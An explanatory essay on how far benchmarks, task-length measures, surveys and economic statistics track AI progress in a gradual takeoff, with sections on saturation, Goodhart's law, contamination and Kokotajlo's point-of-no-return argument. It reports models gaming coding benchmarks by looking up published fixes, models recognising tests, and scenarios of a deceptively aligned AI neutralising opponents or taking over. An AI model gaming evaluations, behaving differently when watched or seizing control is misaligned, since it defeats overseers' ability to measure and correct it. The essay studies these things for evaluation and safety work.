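# The reliability of proxy measures of AI progress in a gradual takeoff

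## What counts as a proxy for AI progress, and what a gradual takeoff is

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of the thing they care about, its target, because they cannot measure the target directly or soon enough. Doctors track blood pressure partly because the strokes they hope to prevent are years away.

Nobody can directly measure how capable an AI system is, how much it speeds up research, or what it will do to wages in five years. Companies, governments and forecasters therefore use proxies, such as scores on standard tests (benchmarks), the length of the tasks that AI can finish, the revenue of AI companies and national productivity figures. AI would be transformative if it changed the world economy about as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Researchers call it a gradual or slow takeoff if AI reaches that level over several years and by visible steps. People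 would then have years of measurements to act on, and they would need to know which ones to trust.

### One benchmark, two targets

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI coding, shows how much a proxy's value depends on the target. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the benchmark as 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects, nearly half of them from a single project. Each task starts from a bug report and the code as it stood before a human fixed the bug. The AI model writes a patch, a proposed change to the code. Software then runs tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

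SWE-bench Verified was a good proxy for the ability to fix small, clearly described bugs in Python projects. The bugs were real, human reviewers had screened the tasks, and Brand and Denain estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They judged that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python code on their own.

Suppose the target is a software team's work and the proxy is SWE-bench Verified. About 90% of the benchmark's tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and 87% are bug fixes. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel et al., 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 and found that coding took about 11% of their week and debugging 9%. Meetings and communication took 12%, designing new systems 6% and reviewing code 5%, and the rest went to eleven other activities such as security work and customer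 support. If an AI did all the coding and debugging instantly and nothing else changed, these developers would get back about a fifth of their week and could do at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much work. A model could therefore go from failing every task on SWE-bench Verified to passing every one, and the team's output might rise by a quarter or less.

The shares are rough because they come from one company, only 8% of the developers invited gave complete answers, and the spread of AI tools has probably changed them since. But the argument holds as long as small bug fixes are a minor part of the job. The benchmark can also understate progress. An AI that learned to design systems and answer support tickets would be far more useful to the team but would score no higher.

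Even for bug fixing, a proxy's reliability depends on exactly what it is meant to measure. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests, although METR, which evaluates AI models, does not dispute that benchmarks are useful for comparing models. Reliability can also change over time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the benchmark gave a strong signal after its release in August 2024, but recommends dropping it because of contamination, which means that models have seen test material in training. A claim that SWE-bench Verified is reliable therefore needs to specify what it is meant to measure and at what date.

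### Three targets

People who follow AI progress mostly want to know about one of three things, and they often slide from one to another without notice.

The most accessible target is *capability on defined tasks*, meaning whether an AI can do a job that has a clear start, a clear end and some way of scoring the result. Benchmarks come closest to measuring this, but score and ability are still different quantities. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* illustrates this with a maths test, where someone who scores six out of ten is not 50% better at maths than someone who scores four. A small rise in score can reflect a large rise in ability, or the reverse, so the shape of a benchmark curve is, by itself, weak evidence about the shape of progress.

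A second target is *the acceleration of AI research*, meaning how much faster AI improves because AI systems do part of the work of improving it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and notes that current benchmarks focus on software engineering and largely miss the choice of ideas. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that AI could take over a growing share of research while progress stays at its present pace, because each new advance may require more work than the last. In that case, how much research AI does would be a poor proxy for how fast research goes.

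The last target is AI's *effects on the economy*, meaning output, productivity, employment and wages. The most extreme effect would be what the economist William Nordhaus called an economic singularity. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* quotes the definition, in which AI and information technology cross some boundary and growth then rises rapidly as improvements feed on each other. A more immediate question is whether AI can do a whole job. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports polling in which people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. It expects more serious disruption of the labour market if that changes.

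These targets can diverge for years. An AI company might greatly speed up its own research without any visible effect on national statistics, and a cheap, mediocre model might change call centres while contributing nothing to research.

### The families of proxy

The measures in use fall into five families.

- Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A capability index merges many of them into one scale. Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks, using models that have taken several of them to work out how hard each one is. The index can therefore compare models released far apart in time, even when the older tests have reached saturation, the state in which the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them.
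- Task length replaces the score with a duration. A model's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that a fitted curve predicts it will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A horizon of two hours at 50% means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the model works for two hours.
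- Trials and surveys look at people working with AI. A controlled trial assigns people or tasks at random to work with or without it and compares the results, while a survey asks people how much it helps them. Both are after uplift, which is how much faster or more valuable the work becomes.
- Company records include revenue, headcount, spending on computing power and logs of what AI systems did. Chan and colleagues would add how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital. For the acceleration of AI research these are probably the most telling data of all, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the companies keep the best of them private.
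- Economic statistics cover whole industries or countries. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) combines several in its Takeoff Tracker, a dashboard that sorts figures on productivity, capital stock and infrastructure into stronger and weaker signals of an AI-driven change in growth.

### Early and late signals

A leading indicator moves before the change it is meant to signal, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Chan and colleagues treat tests of research skill as leading indicators, since an AI would have to be able to do research tasks before a company could hand them over to it. Economic output is a lagging indicator because it can grow faster only after firms have bought the new systems, learned to use them and reorganised work around them.

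Whether a measure is leading or lagging depends on the target, so one measure can be both. The revenue of AI companies lags behind capability, because customers pay for what a model can already do, but revenue may lead national output.

Anyone who uses a leading indicator for early warning has to assume that its link to the target will hold, and that link may fail. For this reason, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab chose to base its tracker on direct measures of economic impact and leave out more speculative leading indicators. Direct measures are more certain, but they give less advance notice.

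### Two kinds of validity

Psychologists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe, such as personality, and their terms are useful for judging proxies. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as how far a score is evidence for claims about that ability. The paper illustrates the assumptions involved with the benchmark GSM8K. The ability it claims to measure is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. Any of these assumptions can fail. A model might have memorised the problems, or it might reason well and put the answer in the wrong format. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53% of the articles introducing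 them offered any evidence of construct validity.

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a result that was not used to compute it. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) takes the relevant result for AI systems to be performance in real deployment. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests, stresses that correcting a dataset's faulty answers may make it cleaner without showing that its scores correlate with anything outside it.

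A test can have one kind of validity and lack the other. SWE-bench Verified measured small bug fixes fairly well but was little help in predicting what a team could ship. The opposite case is easier to overlook. Scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, even across unrelated subjects, so a trivia quiz might predict coding success just because stronger models do better at everything. Nearly any benchmark can therefore look useful, so *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* also checks for incremental validity, which is whether a test adds anything to what a general measure of capability already predicts.

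### Gradual and fast takeoff

The standard definition of a slow takeoff comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with an acceleration that spreads continuously across the economy. A takeoff counts as slow if gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

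Doubling times convert into growth rates by a short formula. If output doubles in $n$ years, average annual growth is $2^{1/n} - 1$.

| Output doubles in | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the present pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The criterion requires about four years of growth averaging 19% before any year of 100%. A takeoff that meets it can still be faster than "slow" suggests. Suppose growth is 3% this year and then doubles annually, to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48%, 96% and 192%. Over the four years from 6% to 48%, output multiplies by 1.06 × 1.12 × 1.24 × 1.48, or about 2.2. Output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year, so the takeoff counts as slow, even though the economy goes from ordinary growth to nearly tripling in a year within six years.

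In a fast takeoff, the intermediate stage is missing or too short. In Christiano's picture of a fast takeoff, discussed in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), growth leaps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. A single year at 30% would not meet the criterion either. Three years at 3% and one at 30% raise output by only 42%, so if growth then hit 300%, the takeoff would still count as fast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the fast view, rejects this picture and expects growth to stay near 5% until an AI kills everyone, in which case the economic figures would never show a takeoff.

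Christiano argues that people will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and that this version will already transform the economy. Yudkowsky agrees that there will be precursors but denies that their impact must be proportionate. He points out that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. The historical record mostly fits a gradual takeoff. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* found only two apparent cases in which world output doubled in some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Both were before 3000 BC and rest on sparse data.

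The term "slow takeoff" has caused a lot of confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older scheme, which AI Impacts cites, defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries and a moderate one as lasting months or years, so much of what Christiano calls slow is moderate for Bostrom. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people use "slow" to mean smooth, and that a smooth takeoff might arrive sooner. "Gradual" is the better name for a transition to transformative AI that takes years and goes through visible intermediate stages.

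Takeoff speed can also be measured by what AI can do rather than by world output. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures how long AI takes to go from being able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, and estimates a 50% chance that this takes less than three years. World output is itself a proxy, and a lagging one, as Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*.

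A gradual takeoff would give people years to compare each proxy with what followed, so they might notice in time if a measure had stopped tracking its target. But nearly everything would be rising together during those years, including the measures that no longer worked, so it is unclear whether gradual change would keep proxies reliable or only make them look reliable.

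## Why a measure that tracks progress can stop tracking it

A benchmark score should rise when, and only when, AI gets better at what the benchmark is meant to measure. This can fail in several ways, each of which shows up differently in the data and needs a different fix.

### Saturation

The simplest failure occurs when scores approach the maximum. Psychologists often model test scores with a logistic curve, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers and $\theta$ is how far the test-taker's ability exceeds the difficulty of the questions. At $\theta = 0$ the score is 50%, and one more unit of ability raises it to 73%. At $\theta = 3$ the score is 95%, and one more unit raises it only to 98%. Ability improves by the same amount in both cases, but a chart of the scores would show a much smaller gain in the second.

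Chance error also shrinks near the top, but not enough to offset the smaller gain. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error of the gap between two scores (roughly, the gap that luck alone tends to produce) is 6.7 points in the mid-range case and 2.5 points near the top. The 23-point gain is therefore about 3.4 times its standard error, while the 3-point gain is only about 1.2 times its own.

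Faulty questions further lower the highest score a model can reach. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to genetics. The best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% with GPT-4 in 2023, but GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2% two years later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating.

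*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error. It calls the result $R$ and computes $e^{-R^2}$, which approaches 1 as the leaders become indistinguishable. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, meaning a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors. That count depends on the formula's settings. To stop huge tests from dominating, the formula treats 10,000 questions as if they were 100. Under other settings, about four in five benchmarks move to a different saturation band, although their order stays much the same. Small tests came out as more saturated, partly because the standard error is larger when a test has fewer questions.

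The usual remedy for saturation is a harder or larger test, or a capability index that links old tests to new ones. Saturation can also be good news, because if the questions are sound and the test is valid, a score near the ceiling means that models have mastered the task.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

A test can saturate without anyone trying to influence it, but a measure can also fail because people act on it. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

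*Regressional Goodhart* is the effect of selecting on noise. If a score is ability plus random error, picking the highest score selects for both ability and luck. With bell-shaped distributions, the share of a lead that reflects ability is $\sigma_G^2/(\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_e^2)$, where $\sigma_G$ is the spread of true ability among the models and $\sigma_e$ is the spread of the errors. If the two spreads are equal, a model that scores 4 points above average is probably only 2 points better than average. This matters at the frontier, where models are close together. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) warns that its 899-question test cannot distinguish models less than about 2 points apart. The symptom is a lead that shrinks on fresh questions. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart to correct for, since anyone who knows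 how noisy a score is can discount it.

In *extremal Goodhart*, the proxy tracks the target over the ordinary range but stops tracking it at the extremes. For example, a wind gauge may under-read in winds stronger than it was built for. SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem near the top of its scale. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4%. Those 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, compared with the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated. A model with no prior exposure to the answers would therefore probably stall at around 84%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled in its written reasoning the name of a parameter that the tests required but the task description never mentioned, which better bug-fixing skill would not have supplied.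 Evaluators can check for this problem by auditing the tasks that models still fail.

*Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone optimises something that correlates with the target but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long. A reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, may then learn to favour length, and selecting answers by its ratings yields longer answers that are no better. The score rises while other measures of quality stay flat, so the remedy is to keep some measures that nobody optimises.

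*Adversarial Goodhart* requires a second party with its own goals. In AI testing, that party can be a developer who wants a good headline, or the model under test, if its training rewarded passing tests by any means. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study for the coding-tool company Cursor, examined runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. An AI auditor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort had looked up the published fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When Jain's team removed the project history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Copied fixes had accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could evidently fix most of those bugs without help.

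The obvious remedy is to seal the environment. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a similar fix but warns that it may be incomplete. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, shows why with an example from the AI developer Poolside. The score of one Poolside model on SWE-bench Pro rose 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, with no matching gain on other benchmarks, because the model had found the solutions in the project history. After the team closed that route, the team still found more of the same behaviour.

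Chasing a flawed score can be useless or harmful, depending on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simple case in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are bell-shaped, the damage is slight. If very large errors are common enough to give the error a thicker tail than the goal, then among the top scores, a higher score goes with a worse result. A loophole that works on hundreds of tasks at once looks like that kind of error, which is a reason to distrust a sudden record on a single test.

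### Training on the test, or on something like it

Models learn from vast amounts of web text, which comes to include benchmark questions. Training on direct copies of those questions can raise a model's score a great deal. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a small model averaged 53.3% after training on about 14,000 examples that included three copies of six benchmarks, against 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored higher still, at 61.2%.

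Developers try to filter copies of benchmark problems out of training data, but the filters miss most reworded copies. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose data is public. They found reworded equivalents for every problem in one coding benchmark and for 76% of the problems in another. Standard filters, all applied together, caught 0.6% and 11% of these pairs, respectively. The team then trained models on reworded questions from half of a reasoning benchmark, mixed in at a realistic rate of about 4 in 10,000. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. In the team's experiments, such gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, though the comparison tests were imperfect, and on one of them the model scored close to chance throughout.

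A developer can also raise a model's score without using any test questions, by training it on similar tasks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, when developers were starting to include more exam-like material in training. For the same computing power, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on the maths test GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, the lead disappeared. On two other benchmarks, the newer models had no lead until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, which suggests that memorised test questions were not the main cause.

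The 7-point gain is real progress for someone who wants a model that answers exam questions, but it misleads someone who wants to know how fast the underlying technology is improving. One remedy for the second problem is to give every model the same extra training before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. On average, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before the extra training and about 88% afterwards (a rise in Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, from 0.52 to 0.76). The models were small, however, and outsiders can rarely retrain a company's best model before testing it.

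### Tasks that are cheap to grade

Benchmark builders need to score thousands of answers, so they favour verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check. Lee points out that real work often differs because goals shift, tasks depend on other people, and colleagues may disagree about whether a job went well. Developers also train models with automatic checks, rewarding attempts that pass. Model performance is therefore easiest to improve on the tasks that are easiest to measure.

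Suppose 30% of a job consists of verifiable tasks. If AI's success rate rises from 40% to 90% on those tasks and from 40% to 50% on the rest, a benchmark of verifiable tasks rises 50 points, while the success rate across the whole job rises 22 points.

The same gap can open inside a single task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tries to expose it by giving a coding agent a written specification and visible tests that check each feature alone, then running hidden tests that combine the features as a user would. An agent that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones has written code to pass the visible tests rather than to meet the specification. Snorkel AI (2026) separates a "basic" solve rate, for code that behaves correctly, from a "tasteful" one that also accounts for code quality. Such measures help, but quality is harder to grade than behaviour, and human graders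 are slow and expensive.

### Tools, effort and spending

A score depends on a model's tools, instructions and budget as well as on the model itself. In Jain's runs on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored 79.5% at its low effort setting and 91.2% at maximum, a gain of nearly 12 points for the same model. In the sealed environment the same change added less than 8 points, so about a third of the gain seems to have come from finding published answers. An instruction to keep working without stopping also led to more attempts to look up answers.

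The number of attempts can change a result even more. Snorkel AI reports how often a model solves a task on a single try, on at least one of three tries, and on all three. If a model had a 60% chance of solving each task on any given try, and the tries were independent, those figures would be 60%, 94% and 22%.

A chart that compares last year's model on a small budget with this year's on a large one combines gains from better models with gains from higher spending. Gains from spending are real progress for a customer willing to pay for them, but evaluators can separate the two by reporting cost beside each score and rerunning older models with the new tools.

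### Models that recognise a test

If a model can distinguish a test from ordinary use, it may behave differently in the test, in which case the result is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which concerns safety tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes two reasons a model may treat a task as a likely test. One is that the task involves higher stakes than models usually face. This does limited harm if the model would treat the same task the same way in real use. The other is that the environment looks artificial, which is a bigger problem because those clues exist only in the test.

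Jain describes a case where the environment revealed that a task was a test. The model had to fix a 2019 bug, but the test machine had a later version of the program, in which the bug did not occur. The model inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. Evaluators can look for this effect by checking whether a model's behaviour changes as they make a test more realistic, and by comparing its behaviour with records from real use. Jain regards the subtler forms as an open problem.

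### Order and rate

A proxy can rank models correctly but misstate the size of the gaps between them. Any distortion that stretches or squeezes all the scores alike preserves their order but changes the apparent pace of progress. For this reason, *EvalBuilder* (2026), which tests benchmarks built by AI, measures the accuracy of the ranking and of the gaps separately.

Model rankings have often held up better than the scores behind them. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) made new test sets for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. On one of them, the 13 models that had led the original test all scored lower, but none moved by more than one place in the ranking. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that ImageNet supports claims about rankings better than claims about error rates. Practitioners seem to have reached a similar view of AI benchmarks. The 19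 whom Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed for *More than Marketing?* (2024) were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models. They could rule a model out because of a low score, but a high score alone was not enough to get it deployed.

Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual show order surviving in one comparison and failing in another.

| Model | Open environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
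| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |

Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 either way, but its lead shrinks from 14.8 points to 6.0. Extrapolating from the open scores would therefore overstate the pace of improvement by a factor of about 2.5. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from ninth place to last among the 18 configurations that Jain's team tested. Rankings become unreliable once models differ more in how much they benefit from a flaw than in how capable they are.

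Forecasting when AI will reach some level requires an estimate of how fast it is improving, as well as a correct ranking of models. Newer models usually beat older ones, so a proxy can rank them correctly for years and still give no usable estimate of that speed.

### What a gradual takeoff changes

Slow change helps most with failures that evaluators can see and fix, because it gives them time to replace a saturated test, close a loophole or rerun old models with new tools. Repeated releases also average out some of the luck in any single score. Models' ability to recognize that they are being tested probably depends more on their capabilities than on how long the transition takes, but slow change at least gives evaluators time to build more realistic tests.

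The repairs may not last long. SWE-bench Verified served for about 18 months before OpenAI dropped it in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Frontier models' scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated from a new audit that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. However, AI agents did much of the inspection, and OpenAI thinks such problems are easier to detect than they were even a short time ago. If checking improves along with the models, repairs might keep pace.

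Other failures get worse with time, as test questions and reworded copies accumulate on the web, developers learn which formats matter, and companies build more training tasks that a computer can grade. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, although the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that privacy doesn't help.

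Errors that grow with capability are the hardest to notice in a gradual takeoff. On SWE-bench Pro, sealing the environment lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than 1 point and Opus 4.8's by about 14. Jain did not see the same escalation in GPT models, so the pattern is not universal. Where it does occur, part of the rise in scores comes from models getting better at finding answers. Poolside's team became suspicious because its model improved so much in one weekend. If the same gain had arrived over ten releases, two points at a time, it would have looked like ordinary progress, and only a comparison with something outside the benchmark would have exposed the problem.

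## Whether a gradual takeoff leaves time for real-world checks

Checking a benchmark against real-world outcomes takes time. People have to put a model to work, wait for the results and collect them, and meanwhile developers build stronger models. A gradual takeoff lasts for years, which seems to leave time for these checks, but they help only if the results arrive before the decisions that depend on them.

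### How deployment supplies corrections

The case for optimism starts from Christiano's picture of AI development. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* summarises it as a series of small advances, each of which several actors adopt and put to wide economic use before the next builds on it. Forecasters could then test their measures at every stage. Suppose a benchmark implies that a new model can handle most customer complaints. Within months, the companies that bought the model will know whether it can. If it can't, researchers can fix the benchmark before they use it on a stronger model.

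One such correction involved a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it (Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

Christiano thinks an AI is unlikely to hide its abilities until it is too late for corrections. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, he argues that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and that this training selects against systems that hold back. He therefore expects that before any AI can design molecular machines, people will have seen one do something slightly less impressive.

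Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), debate another reason to expect feedback. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks AI will have to learn many jobs by doing real tasks inside real organisations, because that is where it encounters the failures it needs to learn from. Developers would then have to produce real-world results to make progress. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, thinks developers might avoid most of this real-world training if skills learned from games, code and simulations carry over to messier work. Narayanan agrees that such transfer would count against his view. He says the most convincing evidence would be a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, that developers had built almost entirely in a lab.

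However, deployment only tests what customers care about. Christiano expects that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend, so commercial failures won't force them to solve it. Widespread customer satisfaction is good evidence for a measure of usefulness, but much weaker evidence about how a far stronger system would behave if it had the chance to take control. Christiano still thinks researchers can learn a lot about alignment from experiments and early failures, but they would have to look for those lessons deliberately.

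### Two effects with separate delays

World output is the broadest real-world check on whether AI has become transformative. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that faster growth in output may come too late to be a useful sign. He thinks the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, could come before the world economy grows noticeably faster, at something like 9% a year or more.

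Kokotajlo argues that faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI's capabilities, each following the relevant capabilities after some delay. Growth accelerates at time $c_G + d_G$, where $c_G$ is when AI gains the capabilities that can speed up the economy and $d_G$ is how long their effects take to spread. The point of no return comes at $c_P + d_P$, which may involve different capabilities and a different delay. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two dates to be close together.

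Suppose the economically useful capabilities arrive at the start of 2030 and take four years to spread, while the capabilities needed for a takeover arrive two years later and take six months to have their effect. The point of no return comes in mid-2032, but growth doesn't accelerate until the start of 2034. Faster growth would come too late to serve as a warning, even though the economically useful capabilities arrived first.

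Kokotajlo gives several reasons why $d_G$ could be the longer delay. New capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day could direct a political faction from behind the scenes, whereas automating ordinary jobs requires AI that is cheaper than the workers. Faster growth also requires new products and factories, which regulation may delay. A takeover might require much less. If the safety method used to build an AI was defective, the AI might only have to help persuade powerful people that the method had worked. Governments might also hoard the best AI, in which case growth would not reflect it.

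Economic history gives him some support. In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett cites the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that technologies such as the dynamo and the computer require costly restructuring and can reduce output at first.

### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo uses European expansion as a historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. World output was still roughly on the path it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually said to have begun in 1760, and growth did not pick up much until about 1850. Kokotajlo thinks European dominance was already very hard to reverse by 1700, about 150 years before growth took off. Christiano once compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution happening 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed,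 150 years would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years.

This is only one case, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on it heavily. It isn't clear, for example, what part of the story corresponds to AI escaping human control. Output was also a poor measure of European power, and better ones existed. Anyone who had counted European ships, forts and colonies in 1600 could have seen much of the change coming. The example is therefore a reason not to wait for growth in output, but it doesn't count against real-world checks in general.

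### When takeoff speed and growth come apart

Kokotajlo would also stop using output to define takeoff speed. He calls a takeoff slower to the extent that five conditions hold before the point of no return: smaller failures give warning, the important AI systems differ from one another, many people are alarmed, several groups share the lead, and the world is already changing in strange ways. He then describes two futures in which this definition gives a different result from Christiano's, under which a takeoff is slow if output doubles over a four-year period before it doubles over a one-year period.

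In one possible future, new AI technology takes years to spread widely enough to affect world output. Meanwhile, weaker systems earn enormous profits and cause visible accidents, and everyone is worried, so the takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's definition. Then someone builds an AI that only appears to share its developers' aims, and it soon neutralises its opponents. Research accelerates so sharply that economic growth jumps from 3% a year to 300%, which makes the takeoff fast by Christiano's definition.

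In the other future, a government joins forces with a leading technology company and requisitions the country's major computing centres. They scale up existing designs until they have a human-level AI, which costs $10,000 per hour of thought and is clever enough to neutralise its opposition quickly. But it is too expensive to transform the economy straight away, and it needs more computing power and has to work around its restrictions. As a result, economic output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year, which makes the takeoff slow by Christiano's definition.

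Growth accelerates after the point of no return in both stories. Where the technology spread slowly, people could have learned a lot before that point from profits, accidents and research trends. They would have had much less evidence from the government project.

### Objections to Kokotajlo's argument

Output can be defended as a proxy because every proxy is imperfect and output is at least concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo answers that he would rather have an imprecise definition of what matters than a precise definition of something else. That is sensible when deciding what to worry about, but a forecaster needs a definition precise enough to show whether a forecast was wrong.

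Another objection is that major economic uses of AI should come before the point of no return, so people could watch the market value of AI companies instead of world output. Kokotajlo largely accepts this and calls market value a significantly better proxy.

A simple model shows why it helps to measure AI separately from the rest of the economy. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else, and notes that AI may have no major effect on the total until it is about to become transformative. Suppose the AI part starts at one ten-thousandth the size of the rest and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output then grows by 3.1%, 3.9%, 11% and 78% in successive years. Anyone measuring the AI part separately could have known its growth rate after the first year, since that rate never changed. Market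 value could move even earlier because investors pay for profits they expect, but their expectations can be wrong.

Another objection is that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so growth should accelerate somewhat first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth requires AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that an AI able to do this might well be able to cause a point of no return too. His reply shows that faster growth need not come first, but it gives little reason to think that it won't.

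In a later review of his own essay, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Christiano thinks companies could deploy an AI system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. He also objected to the historical example. Kokotajlo takes that objection seriously but still thinks the point of no return will probably come before growth accelerates.

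Much of this dispute is about how long $d_G$ and $d_P$ are. Data on how quickly firms adopt AI, and how much it then helps them, provide some evidence about $d_G$, but nobody can safely run the experiment that would measure $d_P$.

### Slow institutions and uneven abilities

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI's effects to lag behind its capabilities. They think advanced AI is a transformative technology that will keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations can adapt than on what AI can do. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such obstacles as permanent, and would ask how regulators could make drug testing faster.

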